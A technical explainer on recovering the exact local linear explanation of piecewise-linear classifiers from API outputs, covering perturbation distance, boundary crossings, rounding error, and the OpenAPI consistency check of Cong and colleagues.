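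In the naive method, a sample's movement along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of h/√3, or about 0.58h, however many features there are. With 784 features, a sample typically lands about 16h from the input, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to any given boundary.

At h = 0.01, a sample's movement towards a given boundary has a standard deviation of 0.0058, about ten times the median margin. This movement should be roughly Gaussian when the boundary depends on many pixels. If it is, about 46% of samples cross a boundary at the median distance. The naive method draws 784 samples, so the chance that none crosses is effectively zero. Even for the image with the largest margin, about 45 of the 784 samples would cross a boundary, counting only the nearest one.

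The method needs one sample per feature, so a crossing becomes more likely as the number of features grows. In the running example at h = 0.1, each neighbour has a 25% chance of crossing x1 = 1, so there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two crosses. With 784 neighbours and the same 25% chance for each, a crossing would be practically certain. Among 784 samples, the largest movement towards a given boundary is typically about 1.8h, so a crossing is likely when the margin is smaller than that.

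This is still much better than the worst case. If the nearest boundary depends equally on every pixel, the hypercube first touches it when h is 1/28 of the Euclidean margin, but only at the corner where all 784 pixels change by the full amount toward the boundary. Random samples almost never come near that corner, so h could be around 15 times larger than this guaranteed safe value before a crossing became as likely as not.

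Estimating the share of images affected at each h requires the whole distribution of margins, and the published percentiles closely fit an exponential one. An exponential distribution with a median of 0.0053 has quartiles of 0.0022 and 0.0106, exactly those Lee and colleagues report for the ℓ1 margin. The Euclidean margins fit almost as well, allowing for rounding. Boundaries scattered at random around the images would produce this distribution.

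For the network with 1,200 hidden units, the exponential fit gives these shares of images with at least one crossing sample:

| Perturbation distance h | Steps in both directions along every axis | 784 random samples from the hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 12% | nearly 90% |
| 0.01 | 73% | practically all |

The axis steps cross boundaries far less often, although there are twice as many of them, because each one moves towards a boundary only in proportion to a single entry of the gradient. An axis step that does cross also spoils only one weight, as described in the previous section.

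The table also shows that crossings become less frequent only slowly as h shrinks. An exponential distribution has no gap near zero, so some images remain affected at any h, and once crossings are rare, reducing h tenfold makes them only about ten times rarer.

### Counting crossings directly

Cong and colleagues counted crossings for their own models, so we can check part of the table against their results. They trained a logistic model tree and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing in the same image format. They then sampled 1,000 test images from each dataset. Their Region Difference is 0 for an image if all the sampled points lie in the image's own linear region, and 1 otherwise. Its average is the share of images with at least one sample that crosses a boundary.

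For ZOO, the baseline that steps in both directions along each axis, this share is the proportion of images whose ℓ1 margin is less than h. At h = 0.0001, Cong and colleagues report an average of 0.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 1% on MNIST. The estimate above was 1.3% for a different MNIST network with two and a half times as many hidden units. Scaling it down by the number of units gives about 0.5%, which is within about a factor of two of the measured shares. Those shares correspond to about 5 and 10 of the 1,000 images, too few to conclude that the two datasets differ.

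The same steps produced no crossings in the logistic model trees. A tree has fewer boundaries to cross because only the threshold tests on the path to a leaf bound its region, and each test involves a single pixel. The average Region Difference rose with h for every baseline. It was 0 throughout for OpenAPI, which chooses its own h for each image.

A crossing sample matters little if the formula on the other side is nearly the same, so Cong and colleagues also report a Weight Difference. For each sampled point, they sum the absolute differences between its D and the input's D over all features, then average over the sampled points and rival classes. OpenAPI scored 0 on this measure too. Their chart axes are marked at 200 and 500 for the trees but at 25 for the networks, which suggests that crossing a boundary in a tree can change the formula much more.

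Weight Difference is a poor guide to the error in the naive method's answer, though, because it averages over samples. If one sample in 784 lands in a region whose weights differ by a total of 100, the Weight Difference is only about 0.13. Region Difference is more relevant to the naive method because a single crossing is enough to make its answer wrong.

### Training for wider margins

Whoever trains the network can push the boundaries away from the data. The obvious way is to reward a large margin during training, but the margin depends on only one unit at a time and divides by a gradient length that may be close to zero, which makes it awkward to optimise. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a smoother penalty called ROLL, short for robust local linearity:

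loss = usual loss + λ · average over hidden units of [‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)]

The first term in the brackets shortens the gradients. The second penalises pre-activations between −1 and 1. Both changes increase |z| / ‖∇z‖. The constants λ and C set how much accuracy the training may sacrifice for larger margins. The results on MNIST were:

| Training | Accuracy | Regions occupied by 10,000 test images | Median Euclidean margin | Median ℓ1 margin |
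|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.0530 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.1593 |

Lee and colleagues summarise this as margins about 10 times larger at equal accuracy, and about 30 times larger when accuracy is one percentage point lower. Those factors fit the ℓ1 margins, but the median Euclidean margins grew more, by about 15 and 50 times. By the same calculation as before, the share of images with at least one crossing among 784 random samples at h = 0.001 would fall from nearly 90% to about 13% at equal accuracy, and to about 4% for the less accurate network.

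In the less accurate network, some similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7, also shared a linear region and therefore an explanation. In the network that kept its 98% accuracy, images that shared a region always had the same label.

Computing the full penalty made each training step about 20 times slower. With an approximation that samples three pixels per step, each step took a little over twice the ordinary time, and accuracy and margins were similar.

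On a recurrent network that identifies speakers from short recordings of Japanese vowels, ROLL enlarged the margins by about 4 times at equal accuracy, and by about 20 times with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. Those settings were tuned on the test data, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

ROLL had much less effect on an 18-layer ResNet, an image classifier trained on 299-by-299-pixel colour photographs from the Caltech-256 dataset. The network has about 270,000 input values, too many to compute exact margins. Lee and colleagues instead changed each value by up to 8/256 and summed the absolute changes in the gradient of the correct class's score across all input values. For random perturbations, the median change was 777 with ordinary training and 732 with ROLL. For the worst perturbations a search found, the medians were 1,118 and 1,047. Both are reductions of about 6%,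 with almost the same accuracy.

The 6% figure suggests that the MNIST gains are a poor guide to how the method would affect explanations of larger models. It doesn't show that the ResNet's margins barely grew, because gradient change and margin are different quantities. A perturbation of 8/256 may cross so many boundaries that moving the nearest one makes little difference. The predictions were much steadier than the gradients. Of 1,024 images altered to distort the gradient as much as possible, the predicted label changed for only 42 under ordinary training and 40 under ROLL.

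### Boundaries move during training

Even without a special penalty, the margins depend on when training stops. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, which lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the regions around the sample points first expanded and then contracted. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network learns general patterns first and then fits individual examples, but say this needs more evidence.

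*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) follows training for much longer and finds a later change in the opposite direction, which it calls region migration. Late in training, region boundaries become much denser near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, than elsewhere. The decline in density around the training data tends to be sharper in deeper networks, and it comes sooner with more training data.

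Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late decline with a network of four 200-unit layers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. During this decline, the network became more robust to adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to fool it. They also found that the density was typically lower with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

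Region migration would widen the margins of inputs far from the decision boundary, so samples around them would cross region boundaries less often. But it would narrow the margins of borderline inputs, whose predictions are often the ones people want explained. The MNIST margins in the previous parts came from networks trained for 20 epochs, so they may not describe the same networks after much longer training.

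These newer results measure the density of boundaries, or local complexity, rather than crossing rates, though a conversion would be useful. Patel and Montúfar define local complexity by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, then averaging the density of boundaries over the noise and the data. Their formula is close to Hanin and Rolnick's sum. Each unit contributes the length of its gradient times the probability density of its noisy bias at the value that would make the unit switch. A unit therefore contributes more when its gradient is long and its pre-activation is near zero, the same conditions that make its margin small.

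The density depends heavily on σ, though. At (0.95, 0.5) in the running example, it is about 4.8 with σ = 0.05 and about 0.0001 with σ = 0.01, although the margin is 0.05 in both cases. With a fixed σ, the measure can show whether boundaries get denser during training, but a customer can't use it to choose a safe h.

Other recent measures have similar limits. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures how far each layer's representation is from the points where that layer's units switch. This distance is measured in hidden activations, which a small change to the input can alter greatly if earlier layers amplify it. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes regions by their volume, number of boundaries and eccentricity (how elongated they are). A long, thin region can have a large volume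 even when every input inside it is close to a boundary.

If the scaling with N continued to hold, a network with a million hidden units would have typical Euclidean margins of about a millionth of the pixel range, small enough for rounding in the reported probabilities to become a problem. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from fully connected networks with about a thousand units. Convolutional networks may also behave differently, since each unit takes input from only part of the image.

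## Why can no perturbation distance be fixed in advance?

Rounding limits how small h can be, because the API reports outputs to a limited number of digits. If h were, say, a billionth of the pixel range for every image, samples would almost never cross a boundary, even with such small margins, but their outputs would be almost equal. Below some distance, the differences between readings are mostly rounding error.

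The running example shows both limits if the API rounds its probabilities to four decimals. These are the weights from one step of size h along each axis at (0.95, 0.5), where the correct answer is (1, 2):

| h | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 | 2.01 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| 0.0001 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

At h = 0.1 the first step crosses the boundary. At h = 0.0001 neither step crosses it, but each happens to raise the reported probability from 0.8754 to 0.8755, so both weights come out as 9.17. At h = 0.00001 the reported probability doesn't change, so both weights come out as zero, as if the inputs had no effect. Values between about 0.01 and 0.05 work well here. The customer can see the rounding, which sets the lower end of that range, but not the margin, which sets the upper end.

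### Some inputs are too close for any h

Cong and colleagues argue that no fixed perturbation distance h suits every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a region boundary. With h = 0.0001, samples around an input less than 0.0001 from a boundary can cross it, and the same problem arises for any smaller h. A distance that suits one model may also fail on another. For example, h = 0.0001 was safe for axis steps in their trees but not in their networks.

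They also argue that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, so some regions must have almost no volume. This argument is weaker, because trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, and a large region can still have inputs right at its edge. It is also unnecessary, since one boundary is enough to rule out a perturbation distance fixed in advance.

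The argument proves that a fixed h fails for some inputs, but there could be very few of them. By the exponential fit in the previous section, random samples at h = 10⁻⁸ would cross a boundary for only about one MNIST image in 50,000. If outputs were exact, one could make failures as rare as one liked by shrinking h, but rounding prevents this.

### How rounding limits h from below

Let η be the largest error in any log-odds reading. With a one-sided axis step, each weight is the difference between two readings divided by h, so its error is at most 2η/h. With a symmetric step, the difference is divided by 2h, so the error is at most η/h. Halving h therefore doubles both bounds.

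For samples in arbitrary directions, U⁻¹ amplifies rounding errors as it does the departures of crossing samples, but rounding affects every reading, including the one at the input itself. For the naive method with 784 random samples, a rough calculation from random matrix theory gives a median error of about 1.4·η/h per weight, compared with 0.6·η/h for one-sided axis steps. The errors from random samples are also heavy-tailed, and about 6% of the time the error in a given weight is more than ten times its median. Marchetti and Bonvin compare two worst-case bounds on this kind of error and find that the two are equal for axis steps, but that the usual bound overstates the error for other arrangements of samples.

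The size of η depends on how confident the model is. The log-odds are ln y_c − ln y_c', and a small error in a probability changes its logarithm by the error divided by the probability. So, approximately,

η = (error in y_c) / y_c + (error in y_c') / y_c'

The smaller probability usually contributes most of the error in the log-odds. An error of 0.0000005 barely changes the log-odds if it is in a probability of 0.99, but changes them by 0.00005 if it is in the rival class's probability of 0.01.

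### What the service reports

Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits rather than a fixed number of decimals. The 32-bit format keeps about 7 digits and the 64-bit format about 16. A probability of 0.0001 is then as accurate, relative to its size, as one of 0.9, so a confident prediction costs little precision. Services that round to a fixed number of decimals lose that advantage. The table shows the smallest h that keeps η/h below 0.1:

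| Reported probabilities | Rival class at 0.01 | Rival class at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 2·10⁻¹⁵ | 2·10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit floating point | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Six decimals | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Four decimals | 0.05 | 5 |

If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a step of 5 is larger than the entire range. The floating-point rows include only the error from storing the two probabilities. The sums inside the network also add rounding errors, so the practical limits are higher, perhaps by a factor of ten.

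The 64-bit row leaves a wide range of usable h. If a service computes in 64-bit arithmetic and returns every digit, h = 10⁻⁸ gives weight errors well below a millionth in a typical draw, and crossings are very rare for networks like the MNIST ones. A customer of such a service could fix h in advance and almost never notice a failure. The range is much narrower in 32-bit arithmetic, and it shrinks as networks grow. If margins fall to a millionth of the pixel range in a network with a million hidden units, h would have to be about 3·10⁻⁷ for random samples. A log-odds error of 10⁻⁶ would then cause weight errors of about 3.

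Rounding can also remove the perturbation itself. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6·10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value of 0.95 gives back 0.95. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a similar effect when perturbing the parameters, rather than the input, of the language model GPT-2 Large in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three digits. Comparing the finite differences with exact derivatives showed that steps that were too small suffered from round-off in the perturbation. The best step depended heavily on model size and precision, so the paper recommends choosing it on the exact model being used, which requires access that an API customer doesn't have.

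When a softmax output is saturated, one probability is extremely close to 1. If the service returns only that probability, p, the customer has to calculate the rival's probability as 1 − p. But p rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. The calculated probability of the rival is then zero, and the calculated log-odds are infinite. If the service reports the rival's probability separately, the 32-bit format can represent it until the log-odds reach about 100.

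Rounding to six decimals is worse, because the service then reports any rival class with a probability below 0.0000005 as zero. The average D_c includes the log-odds against every rival, so a single reported zero makes it undefined. If that zero occurs at the input itself, no choice of h helps.

### A case in which no h is acceptable

Suppose a service reports probabilities to six decimals, the rival class has probability 0.01, and the customer wants each weight accurate to within 0.1. Then η = 0.00005, so h must be above 0.0005, even before allowing for badly conditioned samples.

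For an image with a Euclidean margin of 0.0006, the median in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, the limit on h is much tighter. The largest movement towards the boundary among 784 random samples is typically about 1.8h, so h has to be below roughly 0.0003 to avoid a crossing. No value of h satisfies both conditions. At h = 0.0005, about 15 of the 784 samples would cross the boundary. At h = 0.0003, the chance of a crossing would still be about one in five, and η/h would be 0.17.

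This conclusion depends on the method. Symmetric steps along the axes allow a much wider range of distances, because the median ℓ1 margin in the same network is 0.0053. For an image with that margin, any h between 0.0005 and about 0.005 would work. But if the rival is at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the lower limit rises to 0.05, which is above the upper limit, so the axis steps fail too.

Extra queries also help, because a least-squares fit to twice as many random samples averages out many of the rounding errors. At h = 0.00025, the typical error in a weight would fall to about 0.007, and the chance of any crossing would be about 3%. This works only if the readings differ by several rounding steps, so that their errors are roughly independent. Repeating the same queries wouldn't help, because a deterministic service always rounds the same probability the same way.

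### How large the errors were in practice

Cong and colleagues measured the errors directly, on the same models and test images they had used to count crossings. They read the true D_c from the logistic regression in the image's leaf for the trees and computed it with OpenBox for the networks. They then summed the absolute errors over all 784 weights, a total they call the L1 distance.

They tested the naive method, ZOO and two versions of LIME, each with h = 0.01, 0.0001 and 10⁻⁸. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on perturbed samples. One version used ordinary linear regression and the other used ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

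For every method except ridge regression, the errors rose sharply once h passed a critical value that differed between models and images, and also rose when h became extremely small. No method had any crossing samples at h = 10⁻⁸, so crossings can't explain the increase at small h.

The errors for the networks appear to have been very large. Cong and colleagues plot them on a logarithmic axis with marks at 0.001 and 100,000, and an L1 distance of 100,000 is an average error of about 128 per weight. The axes for the trees each have a single mark, at 0.01 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for MNIST, which suggests that those errors covered a much narrower range.

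Rounding alone could produce errors of that size. If the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, the default in the PyTorch library that Cong and colleagues used, a log-odds error of 10⁻⁶ would be plausible. Dividing that by the perturbation distance of 10⁻⁸ gives an error of 100 per weight, or about 78,000 in total. Badly conditioned samples that cross a boundary could also cause errors this large, so the calculation shows only that rounding is a possible cause. The experiment tested no distances between 0.0001 and 10⁻⁸, where the best compromise between rounding error and boundary crossings would probably lie for a 32-bit network.

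Cong and colleagues attribute the errors at small h to saturated softmax outputs and to large condition numbers, which measure how strongly a system of equations amplifies small errors. Each row of the original equations contains the coordinates of a point, so as h shrinks, the rows become almost identical and the condition number grows. Subtracting the input's equation from the others and dividing the offsets by h gives a matrix whose condition number doesn't depend on h, but the division still amplifies errors in the readings.

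### Why ridge regression returns a constant

Ridge regression had large errors for a different reason. Cong and colleagues found that at very small h, the fitted function always converged to a constant equal to the average of the outputs.

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus α times the sum of squared weights, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that all n samples lie in one linear region and that n is much larger than the number of features. Each feature's offsets have a mean square of h²/3, and the fitted weights are approximately

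D / (1 + 3α / (n·h²))

As h shrinks, the outputs vary less, so ignoring the variation adds almost no prediction error. But the penalty on the weights doesn't shrink. With α = 1 and 10,000 samples, the running example's weights of (1, 2) would be estimated as about (0.25, 0.5) at h = 0.01 and about (0.00003, 0.00007) at h = 0.0001.

The cause is the scale of the penalty, although Cong and colleagues blame the choice of approximate model. Dividing the offsets by h before fitting and converting the weights back afterwards makes the denominator 1 + 3α/n, which is 1.0003 here for any h. The L1 distance may also exaggerate how much the problem matters in practice. The penalty shrinks all the weights by about the same factor, so a heatmap that scales its colours to the largest weight could look much the same, as long as rounding error is small compared with the differences in output.

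### What the theory of step sizes assumes

Choosing h is an old problem in numerical differentiation. For a one-sided difference on a smooth function f, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give the approximate bound

error ≤ |f″|·h/2 + 2η/h

The first term comes from curvature and grows with h, while the second comes from errors in the readings and shrinks with h. Their sum is smallest at h = 2·√(η/|f″|), where the two terms are equal. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives the same rule with L, the limit on how fast the gradient can change, in place of |f″|. The error at the best step is then 2·√(L·η), so making the readings 100 times more accurate makes the derivative estimate only 10 times more accurate.

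The best step for symmetric differences is proportional to the cube root of the rounding error, according to *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations. Ignoring a constant that depends on the function, that step is about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.000006 in 64-bit arithmetic. On the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, symmetric axis steps of 0.005 would cross a boundary for nearly half the images, while steps of 0.000006 would cross one for fewer than one in a thousand.

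Less accurate readings require larger steps, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes for functions that come from a trained network or from measurements. In the running example with four-decimal probabilities, η is about 0.00046 and its cube root is about 0.077. A symmetric step of that size crosses the boundary and gives x1 a weight of about 0.30 instead of 1.

These rules fail on a piecewise-linear function because they rely on curvature. Inside a linear region f″ is zero, so the formula puts the best step at infinity, and at a boundary f″ doesn't exist. The error behaves differently too. Let m be the distance to the boundary along the axis and G the size of the change of slope there. For a one-sided step that meets no other boundary, the bound is

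2η/h, if h is at most m
G + (2η − G·m)/h, if h is larger than m

If G·m is greater than 2η, the bound falls until h reaches m and then rises towards G, so the best step ends exactly at the boundary. If G·m is smaller than 2η, the bound keeps falling towards G but never drops below it. In the running example with four-decimal probabilities, this happens when the margin is below about 0.00023. The best step for a smooth function depends on its derivatives near the input, but here the derivatives at the input give no information about m.

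*Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026) uses a more general rule in which the error from a function's shape is proportional to h^(β−1), where β measures smoothness. For a function with sharp bends, β = 1, so this error does not depend on h. This matches the earlier result for a margin that shrinks with h.

### Choosing h from the readings

Shi and colleagues also propose a search that finds a suitable h from the readings, given the noise level. It calculates

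|f(x + 4h) − 4·f(x + h) + 3·f(x)| / (8η)

and adjusts h until this ratio lies between 1.5 and 6. On a straight line, the numerator contains only errors and the ratio can't exceed 1, so the search increases h. A ratio above 6 means that curvature dominates, and the search reduces h.

The method assumes a smooth function, but it still works for x1 in the running example. With four-decimal probabilities, it tries five values of h and stops at about 0.013. The point at 4h is then just past the boundary, so the ratio reflects the bend. The point at h is well inside the region, and the one-sided difference there gives a weight of 1.05.

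But if the margin is below 16η/G, or about 0.0018 here, the search can accept a step that crosses the boundary. For x2, the search finds no bend because raising x2 never leaves the region, so it keeps quadrupling h until saturation makes the readings unreliable. Searching separately for each of 784 pixels would also take several thousand queries per image.

In the most recent work on this problem, *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, Li, Lam and Peng (2026) also choose the distance from the readings. They study symmetric differences when each reading contains random noise. In a simulated queue, none of three preset distances performed well at every arrival rate, so a fixed h can be unreliable even for a smooth function. They use a small share of the queries to estimate the noise variance σ² and B, one sixth of the third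 derivative. They then set the distance to (σ²/(4nB²))^(1/6), where n is the number of repetitions in the main stage. As the total number of queries grows, the average squared error approaches what they would get if they knew the best distance from the start.

The proof assumes that the function has five continuous derivatives and a nonzero third derivative. In a ReLU network, the third derivative is zero inside a linear region, and the first derivative is discontinuous at a boundary. For x1 in the running example, with exact readings, pilot distances of 0.04 and 0.02 give B = 0, so the recommended distance is infinite. Pilot distances of 0.1 and 0.05 give B = −133, and doubling both gives B = −17. B depends on where the pilot samples fall relative to the boundary, so it doesn't describe the function at the input.

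Optimisation methods for functions with sharp bends often avoid the problem by changing what they estimate. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) takes symmetric differences in random directions at a fixed radius and uses them to minimise a smoothed version of the function. The radius can be fixed in advance because it is part of the smoothed function's definition. The differences estimate the slope of this smoothed function. Near a boundary, that slope mixes the slopes on both sides, so it differs from the D that the naive method is meant to find.

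## How can one tell from outputs alone that all samples came from one region?

One more query is enough to tell. The naive method solves d + 1 equations for d + 1 unknowns, so its solution always fits. An extra neighbour adds another equation, and the d + 2 equations are consistent if all the samples share the input's formula. If they are inconsistent, the customer can discard the samples and try again closer to the input. OpenAPI, the method of Cong and colleagues, works this way and finds a separate perturbation distance for each input, so nobody has to fix one in advance.

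### A spare equation

Take the first unlucky draw from the running example again. The input is (0.95, 0.5), h is 0.1, and the offsets (0.10, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.08) led to the false weights (−1.11, 2.53). Now add a third neighbour at an offset of (−0.03, 0.05). The false weights predict that the log-odds there will be higher than at the input by

−1.11 × (−0.03) + 2.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

The network's log-odds at that point are 2.02, only 0.07 higher. No single linear formula fits all four readings, so OpenAPI rejects the draw.

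OpenAPI then halves h to 0.05 and draws three new neighbours. None can cross the boundary, because x1 can't exceed 1. Suppose the new offsets are (0.04, −0.02), (−0.01, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.03), and the log-odds change by 0, 0.09 and 0.09. The first two changes give D = (1, 2). These weights predict 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 for the third, which matches the observed change, so OpenAPI accepts them.

A disagreement doesn't show which sample crossed into another region. If only the third neighbour crossed, the first two give the right weights, but OpenAPI still rejects them. Rejecting them uses extra queries but doesn't produce a wrong explanation.

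The full procedure for an input of predicted class c is:

1. Query the input and set r, the size of the hypercube, to 1.0.
2. Draw d + 1 neighbours uniformly from the hypercube and query them.
3. For each of the C − 1 rival classes, write down the d + 2 equations for the log-odds of c against that rival.
4. If every one of these systems has a solution, average the resulting D vectors to get D_c, and return it together with r.
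5. Otherwise, discard all the samples, halve r and go back to step 2. Give up after a set number of attempts, which Cong and colleagues put at 100.

Step 4 checks every rival because a crossing can leave the formula for some pairs of classes unchanged.

The paper defines r in two ways. In the text, the hypercube has an edge length of 2r, so r is the perturbation distance h. In the pseudocode, the edge length is r, so h is r/2. The method is correct with either definition, but the value of h after a given number of halvings differs by a factor of two.

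Cong and colleagues argue that existing methods couldn't also shrink the neighbourhood until their approximate models fit perfectly, because the numerical optimisation that trains those models, such as gradient descent, doesn't reach exact solutions. That reason doesn't hold for linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. A linear regression on log-odds that kept halving h until its errors reached zero would be OpenAPI with more spare samples.

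### Why agreement is almost never an accident

Theorem 2 in the paper states that if the d + 2 equations for a pair of classes have a solution, that solution is unique and, with probability 1, equals the core parameters of the input and of every sample. The proof leaves out one equation at a time.

Start by leaving out the equation for one sample, z. By Lemma 1, the remaining d + 1 equations have exactly one solution, (D*, B*), with probability 1. Any solution of the full system must also solve these, so (D*, B*) is the only candidate, and it has to give the correct log-odds at z. Let (D′, B′) be the core parameters at z. Both formulas then give the same value there:

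(D* − D′)·z + (B* − B′) = 0

If the two formulas differ, the points that satisfy this equation lie on a finite number of flat surfaces, as in Theorem 1. (D*, B*) does not depend on the position of z, so neither do these surfaces, and a uniform draw lands on one of them with probability 0. The two formulas must therefore be the same. The same argument applies to each sample, so all of them share one formula.

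With the false weights (−1.11, 2.53), a third neighbour would have passed by accident only on two line segments, which have zero area in the square. Inside the input's region, the segment lies on the line through the input and the second neighbour. Beyond the boundary, it lies on a line through the first neighbour.

### The input is not a random draw

The proof needs a separate step for the input, because OpenAPI doesn't choose it at random. If all d + 1 samples landed in the same neighbouring region, they would all fit that region's formula, and only the log-odds measured at the input could reveal the mistake. They wouldn't reveal it if the neighbouring region's formula gave the same value there.

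Cong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the input comes from a continuous distribution, so it has zero probability of lying on any particular flat surface. The argument holds even though the hypercube of samples is centred on the input, because the input's distribution is still continuous when we know where the samples are. For a single fixed input, we can instead make the simpler assumption that no different formula from another region gives the same log-odds at that input.

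The input (1, 0.5) violates this condition because it lies exactly on the boundary in the running example, where both formulas give 2. Each nearby sample is equally likely to fall on either side. All three samples fall on the left with probability 1/8, and OpenAPI then returns (1, 2). They all fall on the right with the same probability, and it returns (−3, 2). Otherwise it halves r and tries again with the same odds. With 784 features, the chance that all 785 samples fall on one side is negligible, so OpenAPI would keep halving r until it reached the limit on attempts.

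Digital images don't come from a continuous distribution. Their pixels take only 256 values, and in MNIST a large share of the pixels are exactly 0. The boundaries of a trained network are unlikely to pass exactly through such points, but those of a tree are more likely to. If a tree split on whether a pixel was above 0, every image in which that pixel was black would lie on a boundary. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble, since Cong and colleagues report that OpenAPI always finished in fewer than 20 iterations.

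### Iterations and queries

Each iteration takes 785 new queries for a 784-pixel image. The average number of iterations in the experiments gives the following costs:

| Model | Average iterations | Queries per image | Typical final r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Fashion-MNIST | 6.0 | 4,700 | 0.03 |
| Tree, MNIST | 8.6 | 6,800 | 0.005 |
| Network, Fashion-MNIST | 10.3 | 8,100 | 0.0016 |
| Network, MNIST | 10.8 | 8,500 | 0.0011 |

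(The last two columns follow from the iteration counts, and the final r is a geometric mean.) For the MNIST network, OpenAPI needs about 11 times as many queries as the naive method, which takes 785, and 5 times as many as symmetric axis steps, which take 1,568.

The final distances are close to what we would expect from the measured margins. If we scale the margins from Lee and colleagues' larger network to the MNIST network's 484 hidden units, and allow for halving usually overshooting, the typical accepted h should be around 0.0005. The table implies 0.0011 if r is h, as in the text, and 0.0006 if h is r/2, as in the pseudocode. The pseudocode version fits slightly better, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

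The customer gets much better samples for that money. OpenAPI had a Region Difference of 0 across 4,000 runs (1,000 images for each of the four models). If false acceptances happened in more than about one run in 1,300, at least one would probably have appeared. OpenAPI also had the smallest errors of all the methods compared on every dataset.

The computing time is proportional to T·C·(d + 2)³, where T is the number of iterations. For the MNIST network, this is about 5·10¹⁰ steps per image, which is not much for a modern computer. Factorising the matrix once for all nine systems can remove most of the factor C. This works because the coefficients of the equations are the coordinates of the samples, which are the same for every rival class.

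The cubic term is a bigger obstacle. Cong and colleagues mention that the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet are piecewise linear, but they tested no model with more than 784 inputs. A 299-by-299 colour image has about 268,000 inputs, so each iteration would need about that many queries, and the matrix alone would take up about 575 gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Cheaper ways to run the same check

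Most of the queries use distances that have almost no chance of working. Cong and colleagues start at r = 1.0, where any pixel may change by its full range, because the starting value has little effect on accuracy. But it greatly affects the number of queries. Starting at 1/128 instead would skip the first seven iterations and save about 5,500 of the 8,500 queries on a typical MNIST image.

Another option is to screen each distance with a few mirrored pairs before running a full batch. Within one region, the log-odds at x + u and x − u must average to the log-odds at x, so each pair is a test. When one sample in ten crosses a boundary, 20 pairs will nearly always detect it, and they use 40 queries instead of 785. Screening won't catch a distance at which only one sample in a thousand crosses, so a full check is still needed afterward.

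The proof of Theorem 2 also allows a simpler choice of samples. Leaving out one random sample and then the input is enough to show that the weights are correct. The other d samples don't have to be random, provided that they give a unique solution, so they could be steps along the axes, with a single random neighbour as the check. This removes the matrix inversion and the need for the 575 gigabytes, but each attempt still takes the same number of queries.

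In the running example, the axis steps at h = 0.1 gave the weights (−1, 2). At the offset (−0.03, 0.05), these weights predict a change of 0.13, but the true change is 0.07, so the check detects the error. Cong and colleagues didn't try this combination.

### What a tolerance lets through

"With probability 1" holds only in exact arithmetic. On a computer, even a perfect set of samples produces log-odds with small rounding errors, so the d + 2 equations never agree exactly. An implementation has to decide how much disagreement to ignore, and the paper doesn't give a number. The code is on GitHub, where researchcode2, in *OpenAPI*, provides an implementation for Python 2.7. Anyone trying to reproduce the results should take the tolerance from the file openapi_est.py and not guess it, because the guarantee depends on it. (The instructions also list the same command for three different experiments,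 apparently by mistake.)

A tolerance lets a sample cross by a small amount without detection. How much harm this does is easy to calculate when exactly one of the first d samples has crossed and the last one serves as the check. As before, the error in the weights is perpendicular to every offset that didn't cross. The disagreement at the check sample is the error multiplied by the part of the check offset that points in the same direction. The length of the error is therefore

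(disagreement at the check sample) ÷ (distance from the check offset to the flat surface spanned by the offsets that did not cross)

In the rejected draw, the disagreement was 0.0895 and the distance was 0.0412. Dividing the first by the second gives an error of 2.17, which is the distance between (−1.11, 2.53) and (1, 2).

If all three offsets shrink by about half, so that the first neighbour passes the boundary by only 0.0001, the disagreement falls to 0.00018. With a tolerance of 0.001, OpenAPI would accept this draw and return about (0.992, 2.002). The theorem's conclusion is false here because a sample crossed the boundary, but the result would be accurate enough for most customers. The largest error that could pass with offsets of this shape and size is about 0.05.

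No such limit covers every draw, because the check offset can lie very near the surface. With 784 features, its distance is typically about 0.6h, but it falls below 0.01h in about 1.4% of draws. The customer can calculate these distances from the offsets alone and redraw if the distances are too small.

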